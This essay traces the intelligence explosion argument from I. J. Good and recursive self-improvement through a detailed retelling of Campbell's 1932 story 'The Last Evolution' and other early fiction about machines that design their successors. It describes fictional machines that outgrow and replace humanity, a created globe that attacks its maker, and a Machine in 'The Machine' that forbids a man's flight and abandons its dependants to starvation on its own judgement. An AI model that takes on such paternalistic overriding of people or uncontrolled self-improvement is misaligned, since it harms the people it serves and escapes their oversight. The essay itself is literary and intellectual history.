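# The machine that absorbs all knowledge and redesigns itself: an early form of the intelligence explosion argument

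## What is the intelligence explosion argument, and what is its early form?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that occurs because machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its name and its usual form in 1965, and most later writers start from him. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) traces the idea back at least to Good and says it remained theoretical for over half a century. An earlier form of the argument appeared in August 1932, when the magazine *Amazing Stories* printed "The Last Evolution", a short story by John W. Campbell about a machine that contains all of science and builds a machine better than itself.

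The intelligence explosion is still hypothetical, and many researchers reject the idea, as *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes. Others, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, take it seriously enough to ask governments to prepare. Their paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), judges that using AI in AI research has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

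### The argument in three steps

Without its technical vocabulary, the argument runs as follows.

1. Designing machines is intellectual work.
2. A machine better than people at all intellectual work would therefore be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself.
3. The new machine could do the same, and so could the one after that.

The rest of the argument depends on its first step, which is that a machine better than people at making machines would affect what the next machine is like. A machine that merely beat everyone at chess would change chess but not the design of machines.

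The second step rests on a definition from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which describes an ultraintelligent machine as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". If engineers built one, it would by definition be a better engineer than any of them, so it should be able to take the work further than they did. This step is only about ability, and it leaves open whether anyone would set the machine to this work and whether it would have the parts and the time.

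The philosopher Toby Ord finds the third step implicit in Good's definition and the lines that follow it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes it out as a chain in which a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual activities, including building AI. Good is more direct in his paper's abstract, where he predicts that ultraintelligent machines will design all later machines. A machine's successor is the next machine in such a chain, provided the earlier machine did all or part of the design.

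Good's definition is broader than his argument needs. His machine must outdo everybody at everything intellectual, from law to music theory, but steps two and three depend only on its skill at designing machines, so it could be mediocre at law. Recent versions of the argument don't require a machine that surpasses people at everything before the process starts. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and this workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

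They also include speed in their definition, which Good does not. For them, an intelligence explosion compresses advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. The three steps alone don't imply this, because they would still be true if each machine were only a little better than the one before, with the improvements getting smaller and taking longer. To get an explosion, one must also assume that the improvements come quickly and stay large. Good thought this would "unquestionably" happen, and much of the later dispute is about whether that certainty is justified.

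### Campbell and his story

Campbell was 22 when the story appeared and later shaped mid-century science fiction as editor of the magazine *Astounding*, according to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity* (2026). He had already published fiction by then. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Campbell, John W, Jr* dates his first published story to January 1930.

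In *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932), machines think and act without supervision and do all the productive work by the twenty-sixth century. When invaders from another star attack, the machines of Earth build a new one, F-1, and give it everything learned in six centuries of human research and a further century of joint research by people and machines. F-1 takes up a hint from a human scientist, Roal, solves a problem about energy that had defeated people for centuries, and builds a better type of machine, F-2. F-2 builds others and, in the end, a being of pure force that sends the invaders home. By then the invaders have killed off humanity, despite the machines' efforts to save it. Before he dies, Roal draws the general lesson that "the machine can evolve, change far more swiftly than life".

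### Two ideas in one machine

F-1 combines the idea of a mind made from all existing knowledge with the idea of a machine that designs its successor. The two are easy to confuse.

Campbell states the first idea explicitly. F-1's memory holds, in his words, "countless trillions of facts to combine and recombine in the extrapolation that is imagination". On this view, new ideas come from joining old ones, which is usually called recombination. A mind that held all the old ideas could then find combinations that no specialist would. The second idea enters the story when F-1 builds F-2, and it does not depend on any particular theory of where new ideas come from.

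A machine can absorb knowledge without redesigning itself, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine a library that holds every scientific paper ever written, with an index so good that a reader can find the connection between any two of them. A doctor looking for a way to treat a disease might find one there because a chemist had described the right compound forty years earlier for some other purpose. The library has made a discovery possible by bringing knowledge together, but nothing in it can design a better library. Now imagine a small program that sorts lists. Every night it times itself, tries a few changes to its own settings and keeps whichever runs fastest. It redesigns itself in a modest way, but it contains only information about lists and running times.

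So evidence for one idea is not necessarily evidence for the other. If a machine finds a drug by connecting two forgotten papers, that supports the claim about combining knowledge but doesn't show whether machines can design better machines. A program that doubles its own speed supports a claim about redesign, but gives no reason to think that existing papers together contain the cure for any disease.

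Good's argument needs only the second idea. His three steps start from a machine that already surpasses people, however that machine came about. Good expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", a very large network loosely modelled on the brain. In Campbell's story, the second idea depends on the first. F-1 can design F-2 because it can draw on all of science, and it passes its whole memory to F-2.

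The nearest thing to F-1's education today is the training of a language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. During training, the system repeatedly predicts what comes next in a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. Since the text covers nearly every subject that people write about, the system picks up something of all of them. Chan and colleagues observe that progress in AI has historically relied heavily on data from the internet and on demonstrations by human experts. Such data falls far short of "all science", and predicting a text is not the same as storing the facts in it, but developers are following recognisably the same plan of putting what people have written into one system and seeing what it can do with it.

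Language models are also relevant to the second idea. According to the same paper, AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them and help to build their own successors. One kind of system again embodies both ideas, as F-1 did in 1932, so success at one can easily be mistaken for success at the other.

### When does self-improvement become recursive?

The sorting program improves itself every night, but few people would expect it to cause an intelligence explosion, because it gets better at sorting without getting better at finding improvements.

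Good had made this distinction before he wrote his famous paper, in an IBM lecture titled *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He described an organisation as having an aim and a procedure for achieving it. The organisation learns if it uses experience to change the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. The method by which it changes the procedure is also a procedure, which Good called a procedure of type II. If experience improves that method as well, the organisation is doing learning of type II, "and so on". The sorting program learns only in the first sense. If it also recorded which kinds of change had helped in the past, and used the record to choose better changes to try, each night's work would make the following nights more productive, at least for a while.

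This is called recursive self-improvement. A system improves itself or its successor, and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with defining the idea in the 2000s. He was writing about "seed AI", an initial AI built to understand and improve its own design, and he reserved the term for changes that increase a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance at some task. The paper treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the "singularity" as the supposed end state, though many writers use "singularity" loosely for all three.

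"Self" is a slightly misleading word here, because it suggests a program that edits its own files. Ord counts that case, but he also counts an AI that builds an entirely new system, arrangements in which people still do almost all of the work, and processes whose gains soon taper off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows the loop to run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automatic tests and computers, but it is stricter in requiring that what one cycle produces add to the capacity for further improvement. A growing share of AI in the work is not enough to meet that requirement, and a better component may leave the system's general ability to do research unchanged.

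Ord's small early examples include an AI that found better methods for training neural networks, in 2016, and one that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, in 2022. The second helps AI developers because neural networks spend much of their running time multiplying matrices. But neither result alone meets the stricter test for recursion, because neither shows that the next improvement became easier to find. Campbell's machines fit the broad sense of "self" better than the narrow one, because F-1 builds F-2 rather than rewriting itself. F-1 burns out its generators in the process, and F-2 decides that repairs are not worthwhile.

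### How can a story be an early form of an argument?

Good offered reasons for a conclusion, whereas Campbell was writing an adventure story for a magazine. One could fairly object that a story cannot be an early form of an argument, since nothing in it has to be true and its author decides what works, as Campbell decided that F-1 would succeed.

The objection is right that the story gives no evidence that anyone could build F-1, or that F-1 could build something better. But an argument also has a structure, a set of claims about what leads to what, and fiction can contain that. Campbell gives reasons why each event in his story leads to the next. F-1 can solve the problem of energy because it has all of science to combine, along with Roal's hint. It can then design a better machine because of what it has found out. The machines advance so quickly because a machine can change overnight, while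 living things need thousands of years for a step. Each of these reasons is a claim about how knowledge or machines behave, and each could be false. Readers can look for cases that show whether combining known facts produces discoveries of that size, and whether a better designer finds the next design easier.

A story in which a wizard conjures up a brilliant mind with a spell may also end with a mind far beyond the human, but it gives no account of how that mind came about that anyone could check. Campbell's story does, so a reader who rejects it can say at which step it goes wrong.

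He also does somewhat more than tell a story. Roal's remark about machines and life is a general statement with a reason attached, and it would mean the same in an essay. Calling the story an early form of the argument is a claim about this similarity in structure and does not imply that Good had read it.

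## What happens in "The Last Evolution", step by step?

The story is about 7,400 words long, according to *Amazing, March 1961*, Rich Horton's Black Gate review of the issue that reprinted it. Horton finds it "static, boring, contrived". He also repeats a claim by Sam Moskowitz, who introduced the reprint, that Campbell wrote it to replace another story, which the magazine had rejected as too moody. Its literary merit matters little to the argument about machines that design machines, which depends on the order in which the machines appear and what each can do. The story is fairly explicit about both.

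The narrator is a machine that records the events about 125,000 years after they happened. Only near the end does it reveal that it is F-2, which F-1 built. It can describe events from before it was built because F-1 gave it the memories of all the machines then in existence. So most of what the reader learns about the machines' good intentions comes from one of them, though nothing in the plot contradicts it.

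### The world of 2538

The machines became fully independent around 2500, after six centuries of development. They easily provide for human needs and otherwise live contentedly among themselves. The human population, close to ten billion in 2100, has fallen to barely two million, for reasons Campbell doesn't give. Most people spend their time on games, athletics and mock battles. A few explore other planets, and fewer still do science, in partnership with the machines. People and machines also share the government, since the story mentions both "Man-rulers" and a chief of the machine rulers.

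People built these machines to help and cooperate, and the machines have no memory of any war. When strangers arrive, the machines have trouble believing that anyone would destroy just to possess, because dividing the goods would be easier. They accept that the strangers are invading only because Roal, one of the two greatest human scientists, tells them so.

### The invasion

The invaders, whom the narrator calls the Outsiders, are squat creatures with horny skin and three eyes. They first send a hundred ships. Tiny investigating machines, about three inches across, slip aboard, and before the crew shoots one down, it discovers that the Outsiders have hardly any intelligent machines and that they run their ships by annihilating matter. Scientists on Earth have known about this "Ultimate Energy" for six hundred years, but nobody has learned to release it. Earth's machines can only blast atoms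 apart, which yields much less energy.

Earth has no weapons, so in a few hours the machines adapt explosives meant for blasting and a heat ray meant for furnaces. The explosive torpedoes destroy about half the fleet. The heat rays do nothing, because the Outsiders use the same ray and have a screen against it. The other fifty ships reach Earth and sweep its settlements with a green beam that burns out the nerves of people, kills every plant and microbe, and leaves machines unharmed. Six settlements die before a new supply of torpedoes brings down the last ship. Nearly ten thousand more ships are a few days behind.

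Roal tells the machines that they are the Outsiders' most dangerous enemies because they can live anywhere and change themselves at once. As he talks, a science-machine named X-5638 works out how to make the Outsiders' screen and builds one into its own body, using elements it transmutes from the soil. This is the first redesign in the story, and it comes before F-1 exists. X-5638 alters itself instead of building a successor, but it gains only a shield and, as far as the reader learns, gets no better at inventing.

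Most people now read the text of the 1961 reprint, which garbles this speech. In the original *Amazing Stories* (1932) text, Roal says that the Outsiders "don't realize" how dangerous the machines are. The reprint leaves out the negative, which reverses his meaning. The original must be right, because Roal goes on to explain that the Outsiders probably can't conceive of an intelligent machine.

### From F-1 to F-2

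The scientists then divide the work. Roal leads a small group that looks for a way to annihilate matter, and his human colleague Trest leads another that studies the green beam. Nearly all the machines, under one called MX-3401, build F-1 instead of working on either problem directly.

F-1 has a much larger case, stronger generators and more tentacles than earlier machines. The science-machines load everything they know into its new type of memory units, filling only about a tenth of them. The builders then add a greater "sense-receptor" and a new kind of "thought-combine", apparently the part that puts facts together. They finish in a day, then slowly raise F-1's "rhythm of thought" until it becomes conscious and then intelligent.

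F-1 first asks Roal what he is thinking. Roal is lying on a couch, thinking about hydrogen. A hydrogen atom has one proton and one electron, whose opposite charges attract each other. The electron falls inward in steps, giving off a flash of radiation at each one, then stops at a certain distance from the proton. Roal wonders what holds it there. He supposes that electric force curves space, more strongly as the two particles get closer. If the electron got inside the forbidden region, he thinks, perhaps the pair would curve space "beyond all bounds" and end up in a new space. The story's energy source is imaginary, because it assumes that a proton and an electron would destroy each other if they touched, and real ones don't.

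F-1 finds that no logic leads up to Roal's idea, but that the idea is perfect when F-1 works backwards from it. It starts building at once, sucking in air and transmuting it into metal. It builds F-2, a small torpedo-shaped machine about half the size of Roal. To start F-2, F-1 sends so much power into it that F-1 burns out and a science-machine standing too close melts. F-2 dissolves F-1's metal and draws it in.

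F-2 can annihilate matter, which solves the energy problem. It explains that people store memories in molecules and the older machines store them in atoms, while its own are "electronic" and have no limit. F-2 next builds a smaller machine, C-R-U-1, to coordinate the others. C-R-U-1 immediately objects that they have solved only part of the problem, because they cannot stop the green beam and have no means of attack. (The reprint again omits a "not", which makes it read as if they do have one.) F-2 asks for a living thing, and someone brings a guinea pig. Minutes later, F-2 reproduces the green beam and kills the animal with it. It says it believes no screen against the beam exists.

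### The battle and the dome

C-R-U-1 directs the machines, which take some hours to build a great automatic factory on bare rock near Denver. The factory takes some hours more to produce thousands of tiny, intelligent warships, armed with the green beam and powered by the new energy. F-1 had found a more efficient way to release this energy than the Outsiders have, so each tiny ship can hold its own against a giant one.

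The defenders still lose. The Outsiders have slightly more ships, and the spare ships help the others. After the green beam kills the crews of dozens of ships, the Outsiders raise a curtain of "blankness" that blocks it, which F-2 had thought impossible. The small ships rush at their targets and vanish. Half an hour later, 9,633 of the Outsiders' ships fly on to Earth, form a line from pole to pole and kill everything alive beneath them.

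In Denver, Roal and Trest watch this on screens and expect to die within half an hour. F-2 comes in with six machines, admits that it was mistaken about the protective screen and says that it has now found it, "but too late". The six machines have enough power to protect two people. The dome they raise takes two minutes to form and begins to buckle when the beams hit it, so F-2 builds another machine on the spot to hold it up. Projectors on the ground finally drive the fleet away, but by then nothing else on Earth is alive.

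### The two globes

Under the dome, Roal predicts that the last stage of evolution will be a machine made of "pure, living force" instead of metal and crystal. F-2 promises to build this machine. F-2 goes outside in daylight, smooths a patch of rock and builds a power plant nearly five hundred feet high, finishing long after sunset.

The plant produces a violent storm for half an hour, which clears to reveal a white globe, barely a foot across, floating above the plant. F-2, the globe's maker, tries to read its mind and cannot. F-2 sends the plant an order, which the narrator doesn't describe, and tries again. This time the globe answers that material things are inefficient and that it "can exist quite alone". It fires at F-2, which has already moved. A far stronger beam from the plant then catches the globe and shrinks it to nothing.

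F-2 starts again, and by sunrise a second globe floats above the plant, golden with a violet halo. It tells F-2 that F-2 failed once and came near to "destroying all things", but has now planted the seed. "I grow now", it says, and it doubles in size to about three feet while everyone nearby feels a rush of well-being.

The globe then flies to the Outsiders' fleet, which is on its way to kill all life on Mars. It turns the flagship inside out and back without damaging it, then sends a beam through the ship's best screen. It also holds everything on board in its current state, so that nothing can be opened, shut, warmed or cooled. It tells the Outsiders to go home, and they do. In the narrator's time, countless millions of beings of force like the globe live in the solar system. F-2, worn and oxidised, is the last of its type.

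### The machines in order

The table lists every new machine that plays a part in the chain or in the defence after the first attack.

| Machine | Who designed it | What it knew or could do that earlier machines could not | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-1 | Nearly all the science-machines, under MX-3401 | Held all of science in one memory, with a new type of "thought-combine"; could turn Roal's guess into a working design | "A day" |
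| F-2 | F-1, using Roal's guess | Annihilated matter for energy; had electronic memory without limit | No figure; part of one night |
| C-R-U-1 | F-2 | Coordinated the other machines by design | No figure; the same night |
| Factory and small warships | The machines, under C-R-U-1 | Made and used thousands of armed ships running on the new energy | Hours for the factory, "hours more" for the ships |
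| Six shield machines | F-2 | Protected two people from the green beam | No figure for building them; two minutes to raise the dome |
| Dome-support machine | F-2 | Held up the dome with a violet beam | "Moments" |
| Power plant | F-2 | Could produce beings of pure force | From daylight until long after sunset |
| First globe | F-2, through the plant | Existed without matter; blocked F-2's attempts to read it | Half an hour |
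| Golden globe | F-2, through the plant | Grew by itself; stored memory in space itself; could overpower a whole fleet | No figure; ready by sunrise |

The chain takes between two and three days, from the start of work on F-1 to the golden globe. But the steps don't get steadily shorter. F-1 takes a day and F-2 a few hours, and then the power plant takes F-2 most of another day, presumably because it is so large. Roal calls machines fast only in comparison with living things, and never claims that each machine will design faster than the one before.

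Campbell also brings the process to an end. The narrator calls the beings of force "eternal, and omniscient" and says that the last evolution has taken place. Omniscient beings would have nothing left to discover, and the narrator mentions no further type of being in the 125,000 years that follow.

Until the end of the story, each new machine is a means to a goal other than better machines. The science-machines want the secret of the energy, F-2 wants to stop the beam, and both hope to save the people. When F-2 makes the globes, it does set out to build a higher kind of machine because Roal has foretold one, but it also still has an enemy to drive away. Nobody in the story gives a machine the goal of making better machines for their own sake, whereas the characters in Campbell's later story "The Machine" do.

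### Where new ideas come from

The story begins with a theory of two kinds of imagination. Machines reason from facts to what must follow from them. They are slow but always reach the right answer. People reach the result sooner but see it dimly, "without knowing the why, nor the how". *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a book chapter on self-reproducing machines in early fiction, interprets the partnership as one in which human creativity complements the machines' logic.

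F-1 turns to Roal within moments of waking up, which complicates the narrator's theory that imagination is only recombining facts. If the theory were right, F-1 should have needed nobody.

The number of possible combinations could explain this. A trillion facts can be paired in about 500 billion trillion ways, not counting groups of three. A machine that worked through them all might eventually find the answer, as promised in the opening, but the fleet would arrive first. A good guess narrows the search, and checking a guess is often much easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers, other than 1 and 8,051, that multiply to 8,051, but anyone who hears "83 and 97" can check it in a minute. F-1 does something similar when it works backwards from Roal's idea.

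This reading fits most of the text, but not F-1's remark that no logic could make the step at all. If F-1 is right, Roal did more than save time, because the machines would never have found the answer alone. The opening's claim that machines always reach the conclusion in the end would then be wrong. The story includes both views and doesn't resolve the conflict.

F-2 does make some discoveries without human help. It works out the green beam and later the screen against it, though it already knows both are possible because the Outsiders have them. For its largest project, it returns to Roal's imagination. It tells him that human brains have "leapt ahead of us" and that it will now build what he has hinted at. So human guesses start the chain's two biggest advances, the new energy and the being of force. The chain stops soon after people die out, so the reader never learns whether it could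 have continued without them.

### Who kills humanity?

The Outsiders kill all but two people with the green beam, in two waves. The narrator says that the two survivors, Roal and Trest, have since passed into oblivion like the older machines, but doesn't describe how they died. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* likewise notes that the machines don't cause humanity's end. No machine built on Earth harms a person in the story. The one that turns violent, the white globe, attacks F-2.

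The machines try to save people at every stage. When it is over, F-2 tells Roal and Trest that the machines fought with all their powers and have failed. Even the golden globe takes no revenge. It says it could deal with the killers, but destroying them isn't necessary.

Campbell gives the Outsiders a thin motive for exterminating life. They want the planets and treat intelligent life as an obstacle. A blog post called *Mentatype* (2021) complains that they do it only because the plot requires it, which is a little harsh.

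The most disturbing lines in the story come from a human, Roal, who calls people parasites, first on plants and then on their own machines, and suggests that nature has removed them because they would hold the machines back. "Man is gone, and it is better", he tells Trest. F-2 is kinder to the dead and promises to carry on "with the spirit of your race". In a closing note, the narrator, who seems to be whoever passed the record on to human readers, agrees with Roal that machines are better than man. The story thus presents the replacement of people by machines as good, but the machines do nothing to bring it about.

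The original editors paid more attention to this theme than to the chain of designs. In their introduction in *Amazing Stories*, they call reaching the "acme of evolution" a common dream and ask how many people would give up their human weaknesses for it. *Mentatype* rightly objects that the story never addresses this question. Nobody offers Roal or Trest the chance to become a being of force.

### What the story leaves out

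The machines had what they needed to make F-1 long before the Outsiders came. They had been thinking independently for decades, they had all the knowledge from the joint research, and the job took one day. Yet the energy problem had gone unsolved for six centuries, and Campbell doesn't explain why nobody had tried pooling the knowledge before. *Mentatype* suggests that the war stimulated a sudden burst of machine evolution, and that there might have been none in peacetime. Campbell probably intended this, but it explains only why the machines hurried, not why such curious and capable researchers had missed such an easy step.

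*Mentatype* also observes that no long research programme precedes the inventions. The heat rays are useless, F-1 burns out, F-2 is mistaken about the screen and the first globe tries to kill its maker, but these are mostly setbacks in battle or side effects of machines that work. No prototype fails to start, and no promising theory turns out to be false after months of effort. F-1 checks Roal's idea by reasoning alone and then builds it into F-2, without first testing whether matter can be annihilated in that way. The only laboratory experiment, with the guinea pig, succeeds at the first attempt.

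The designers run short of nothing except time. They get metal by transmuting air or soil, and they always have enough power and the right tools. Supplies do matter in the fighting, where the defenders use up their torpedoes in the first battle and have slightly too few warships in the second.

The story also gives little reason why each new machine should think better than its maker, a more serious omission for the later argument. F-1 has a "widely different" thought-combine, but the story doesn't explain how it differs or why it should produce better thoughts. F-2 has more energy and memory than F-1, which would let it build bigger things and keep more facts but wouldn't obviously make it a better thinker. The golden globe announces that its intelligence is beyond the Outsiders' comprehension. The story therefore shows each machine building something more powerful than itself, but mostly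 asserts that the new machine is also more intelligent.

No one explains why the second globe is kind, either. F-2 makes both globes with the same equipment, a few hours apart. The second is a different colour, it grows after it appears, and C-R-U-1 is present by the time it is complete, but the narrator doesn't connect any of this with the globe's character. The golden globe says that F-2 failed the first time but doesn't say what the mistake was, and F-2 never describes changing anything before trying again.

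## Which other stories had the idea, before and after 1932?

F-1 gathers all of science and then designs F-2. Many other fictional minds do one of these things, but very few do both. The stories are easy to lump together because so many end with machines ahead of people, so it helps to ask whether each machine gathers all existing knowledge and whether it designs its successor.

Good's argument requires the machine itself to design the next one, which means working out what that machine should be like. A machine that only copies itself designs nothing. A line of machines can also get better without any machine designing the next one. People may improve each model, or accidental differences between copies may leave a few that work better and last longer, as in Darwin's account of living things.

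### Machines that breed

In *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Taylor and Dorin trace the history of machines that reproduce and evolve in fiction. They begin with Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), whose narrator looks at industrial Manchester and calls machines making machines a "mystery of mysteries". Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* fifteen years later, and writers soon applied its ideas to machines.

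The most important predecessor was Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand. In June 1863 he published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He observed that machines had developed far faster than plants or animals, and concluded that people "are ourselves creating our own successors". By "successors" he meant whatever would take humanity's place, not the next machine in a chain. Roal makes the same comparison of speeds in Campbell's story, sixty-nine years later.

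Butler expected the machines to depend on people at first for fuel, repairs and offspring, and so to treat people kindly, much as people treat horses and dogs. He also imagined that they might later reproduce in ways nobody could yet conceive. His remedy was to declare war on the machines at once and destroy every one of them, though it is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. Luke Muehlhauser quotes the remedy in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), where he opens a timeline of early worries about AI with this letter. Two years after the letter, Butler wrote another to the same newspaper, describing machines as extensions of the human body that improve the species.

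Samuel Butler gives his fullest version of the idea in the novel *Erewhon* (1872), which describes a country that destroyed most of its machines long ago. Three chapters set out the reasons. Butler argues that machines reproduce as a population, even though no machine gives birth to another of its own kind. Other machines have made nearly all of them, much as bees help flowers reproduce. He adds that "there seem no limits to the results of accumulated improvements" if each generation inherits them.

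*Erewhon* contains close to half of the intelligence explosion argument, because its machines improve without a ceiling, each improvement building on earlier ones. But people make the improvements. They spend enormous labour and thought on breeding better machines because they believe it is in their interest, so the pace depends on human effort. The harm Butler describes also comes from dependence. Machines make everyone's powers more equal, so the weak no longer die out and the human body slowly degenerates.

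Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, came nearer to a thinking machine in "Ye Machine", a paper he gave to a Cambridge debating society in about 1867. He described what was in effect a robot, with a brain made of wheels connected by bands. Whenever two wheels moved at the same time, the band between them tightened, so that moving one would later tend to move the other. The machine could therefore learn associations, and it could also learn from whether its actions turned out well. Marshall then supposed that it might make others like itself, with slight differences that arose by accident rather than by the machine's design. The ones that found fuel most easily would last longest.

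George Eliot's "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), is a dialogue about machines that reproduce and evolve by natural selection while people lose first their jobs and then their faculties. As Taylor and Dorin describe it, these machines also improve through selection rather than by deliberately building better ones.

### Minds that know everything

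Other writers imagined putting all knowledge in one place. The earliest, Jonathan Swift, was making fun of the idea. His *Gulliver's Travels* (1726) describes an "Engine", a room-sized frame that holds every word of a language on small blocks joined by wires. Pupils turn cranks to shuffle the blocks, and scribes write down any run of words that seems to make sense. The inventor promises that even the most ignorant person can use it to write books of philosophy, law or mathematics. HILOBROW's *Radium Age AI* (2022), a survey of early fiction about thinking machines, lists the Engine first.

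Swift's Engine is a joke about recombination. It contains every word but no facts, and it cannot tell a good sentence from a bad one, so people have to read everything it produces. Campbell took the same basic idea seriously two centuries later. His F-1 combines facts instead of words and can check the results itself.

In J. D. Beresford's novel *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), a child takes in the knowledge instead of a machine. Victor Stott is born with an enormous head and superhuman intelligence, and a rich landowner named Challis gives him free run of a large library. The writer Ted Chiang says in a Literary Hub essay that critics generally consider the novel the first fictional treatment of superhuman intelligence. Victor builds nothing, and he dies before he can do much. After talking to him, Challis comes to the terrible conclusion that ignorance is what makes thinking enjoyable,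 and that "perfect knowledge implies the peace of death". Chiang doesn't believe this and doubts that any scientist does. Campbell's story ends with omniscient beings, but his narrator is delighted with them.

Chiang also points out that Victor's death spares Beresford having to imagine what such a mind would do. Campbell came to think the problem couldn't be solved. In the 1960s, when Campbell was editor of *Analog*, Vernor Vinge sent him a story about a superintelligent character, and Campbell returned it with a note saying, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In 1932 he had avoided the problem by having F-2 describe what the golden globe does to the enemy fleet but very little of what it thinks.

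In Lionel Britton's play *Brain* (1930), a philosopher proposes in about 1950 that a giant computer should run human affairs. By 2100 a brotherhood is trying to build it, and in the far future it is in charge. Anyone with a strong research project can apply to pursue it under the Brain's control, and the highest honour is to work inside the Brain. It outlasts every other form of intelligence on Earth and survives until a wandering star destroys the planet fifty million years from now. The Brain is thus at the centre of everything people find out, which comes close to F-1's education, but in HILOBROW's account of the plot it never builds a better Brain.

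### Machines that design

A machine can rebel without being able to design anything. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" into English, the rebelling robots do nearly all the work in the factory that produces robots, but the formula for their living material was written by a human and is kept in a safe. Without it they can't make more robots, and they will die out as they wear out.

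In *The Mind Machine* (Williams, 1919), an inventor, Dr. Evans, pours a blue liquid into a metal brain case and finds that it has come alive. Evans wanted to make machinery "intelligently automatic", so that it would run without human care. Revolutionaries steal the machine and spend nearly seven years studying and perfecting it, so here again people make the improvements. The machine then throws off their control and passes its will to other machines all over the world. Trains run wild, lifts crash, and men load the guns that destroy their own cities because, the narrator believes, machines "devised for that very end" have hypnotised them. Williams doesn't make clear who devised those machines. If the mind machine did, it is a designer of sorts, but of weapons rather than better minds. In the end, the machines seem to turn on each other and smash themselves to pieces.

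Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926) raises the same difficulty. An atom-powered metal brain builds an army of robots three hundred feet tall. The robots are bigger than the brain, but the plot doesn't require them to be more intelligent.

The clearest earlier example of machines that design their successors is "Automata" by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, which *Weird Tales* printed in September 1929. It has three episodes. In the first, a scientist tells a learned society that machines will soon take over what people do. In the second, intelligent machines are everywhere and hardly anyone has children. In the third, machines no longer need people. One of the last men alive is drawing a picture, which is among the few tasks machines can't do because it takes imagination. He fails to finish it properly, and the machines condemn him to death. According to Taylor and Dorin, these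 machines reproduce and design their offspring, and Wright imagined them by extending the accelerating technical progress of his day into the far future.

So Wright described the second of F-1's two abilities in print three years before Campbell did. He also reserved imagination for humans, as Campbell partly does. His machines can design new machines but can't draw a picture, which oddly implies that designing a machine takes no imagination. Campbell assumes it does, since F-1 can't design F-2 until Roal has had his idea.

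### Campbell before and after "The Last Evolution"

Campbell had written about clever machines before 1932. In "When the Atoms Failed", his first published story, a powerful calculating machine helps the hero, a physicist, with his equations, but it neither absorbs all knowledge nor redesigns itself. The invading machines in its sequel of the same year, "The Metal Horde", are a closer match because they can think, but intelligence alone doesn't amount to either ability. Histories of the subject, including *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, begin their discussion of Campbell's work with "The Last Evolution". That makes 1932 the earliest secure date for the whole idea in his fiction, though he may have had parts of it sooner.

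He returned to the subject in "The Machine", which appeared in *Astounding* in February 1935 under the pen name Don A. Stuart, according to Telltale Books' *The Machine*. In the story, a human-like race on a distant planet builds a thinking machine and gives it the task of making better versions of itself. This is closer to the later argument than "The Last Evolution" is in one respect, because self-improvement is the task itself rather than a means to something else, and each better version should be better at it.

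The plot, however, begins early in the twenty-second century, thousands of years after the self-improvement. The Machine has been looking after people on Earth since the 1950s. It grows their food, warms their air, and has got rid of disease. Nearly everyone plays games or lies in the sun. A few hobbyists grow vegetables in soil or read old books, and one of them, Tal Mason, has built an aeroplane from old plans, but the Machine forbids him to fly it because it isn't safe. Then everything stops, and the Machine announces that it is leaving.

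The Machine's makers had told it to make their lives better, and it took this to mean doing whatever they needed done. With no problems left to solve, they gradually lost the ability to solve any. After many generations they understood so little that they worshipped the Machine as a god. It concluded that its help was defeating its purpose. Because the help itself was causing the decline, better help could not fix it, and the only way left to carry out its instructions was to leave and let them learn to live without it. It then came to Earth, where it did the same things and saw the same decline begin, and it is now leaving again for the same reason.

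The Machine cares more about the long-term condition of the race than about the people alive at the time, so its kindness is rather grim. It tells people not to worry, since plenty of hobbyists know how to grow food. Most of the others starve, fight or turn to cannibalism. Mason leads a small group north to an abandoned city, where they live by their own work. But a few generations later their descendants drift south, where food grows on the trees, and start to worship the memory of the Machine, so its departure fails to achieve even what the Machine intended.

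Strangely, too, a machine so much better than its makers repeats on Earth the mistake it made at home. It doesn't adjust the amount of help or teach people anything first, and as it leaves, it plans to find people on another planet to help. Campbell wanted a story about dependence, so he needed the Machine to be both all-powerful and slow to learn from experience. He explains its power by self-improvement, but doesn't ask how self-improvement should have affected its judgement.

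"Rebellion" (1935), the second of the story's two sequels, contains another chain of improvement. Aliens have ruled the Earth for three thousand years and have bred people into obedient types. The human who manages the breeding programme secretly begins to breed for intelligence and initiative. He picks a successor even cleverer than himself to carry on the project, and after a few generations there are people intelligent enough to force the aliens off the planet. The structure resembles that of Good's argument, with people in place of machines, but the speed of improvement is limited because each step has to wait for children to grow up.

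### Leinster, Brown and others

Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe", which Campbell published in *Astounding* in March 1946, is about a machine that produces new knowledge but doesn't redesign itself. Every home has a "logic", a machine with a screen and keys that draws on central stores of recorded facts. Joe, a logic with a slight manufacturing defect, begins to answer any question that people ask any logic, including how to get away with a crime. In its answers, it combines facts from the stores to work out things that nobody knew. Joe never tries to build a better logic, and the trouble ends when a repairman disconnects it and hides it in his cellar.

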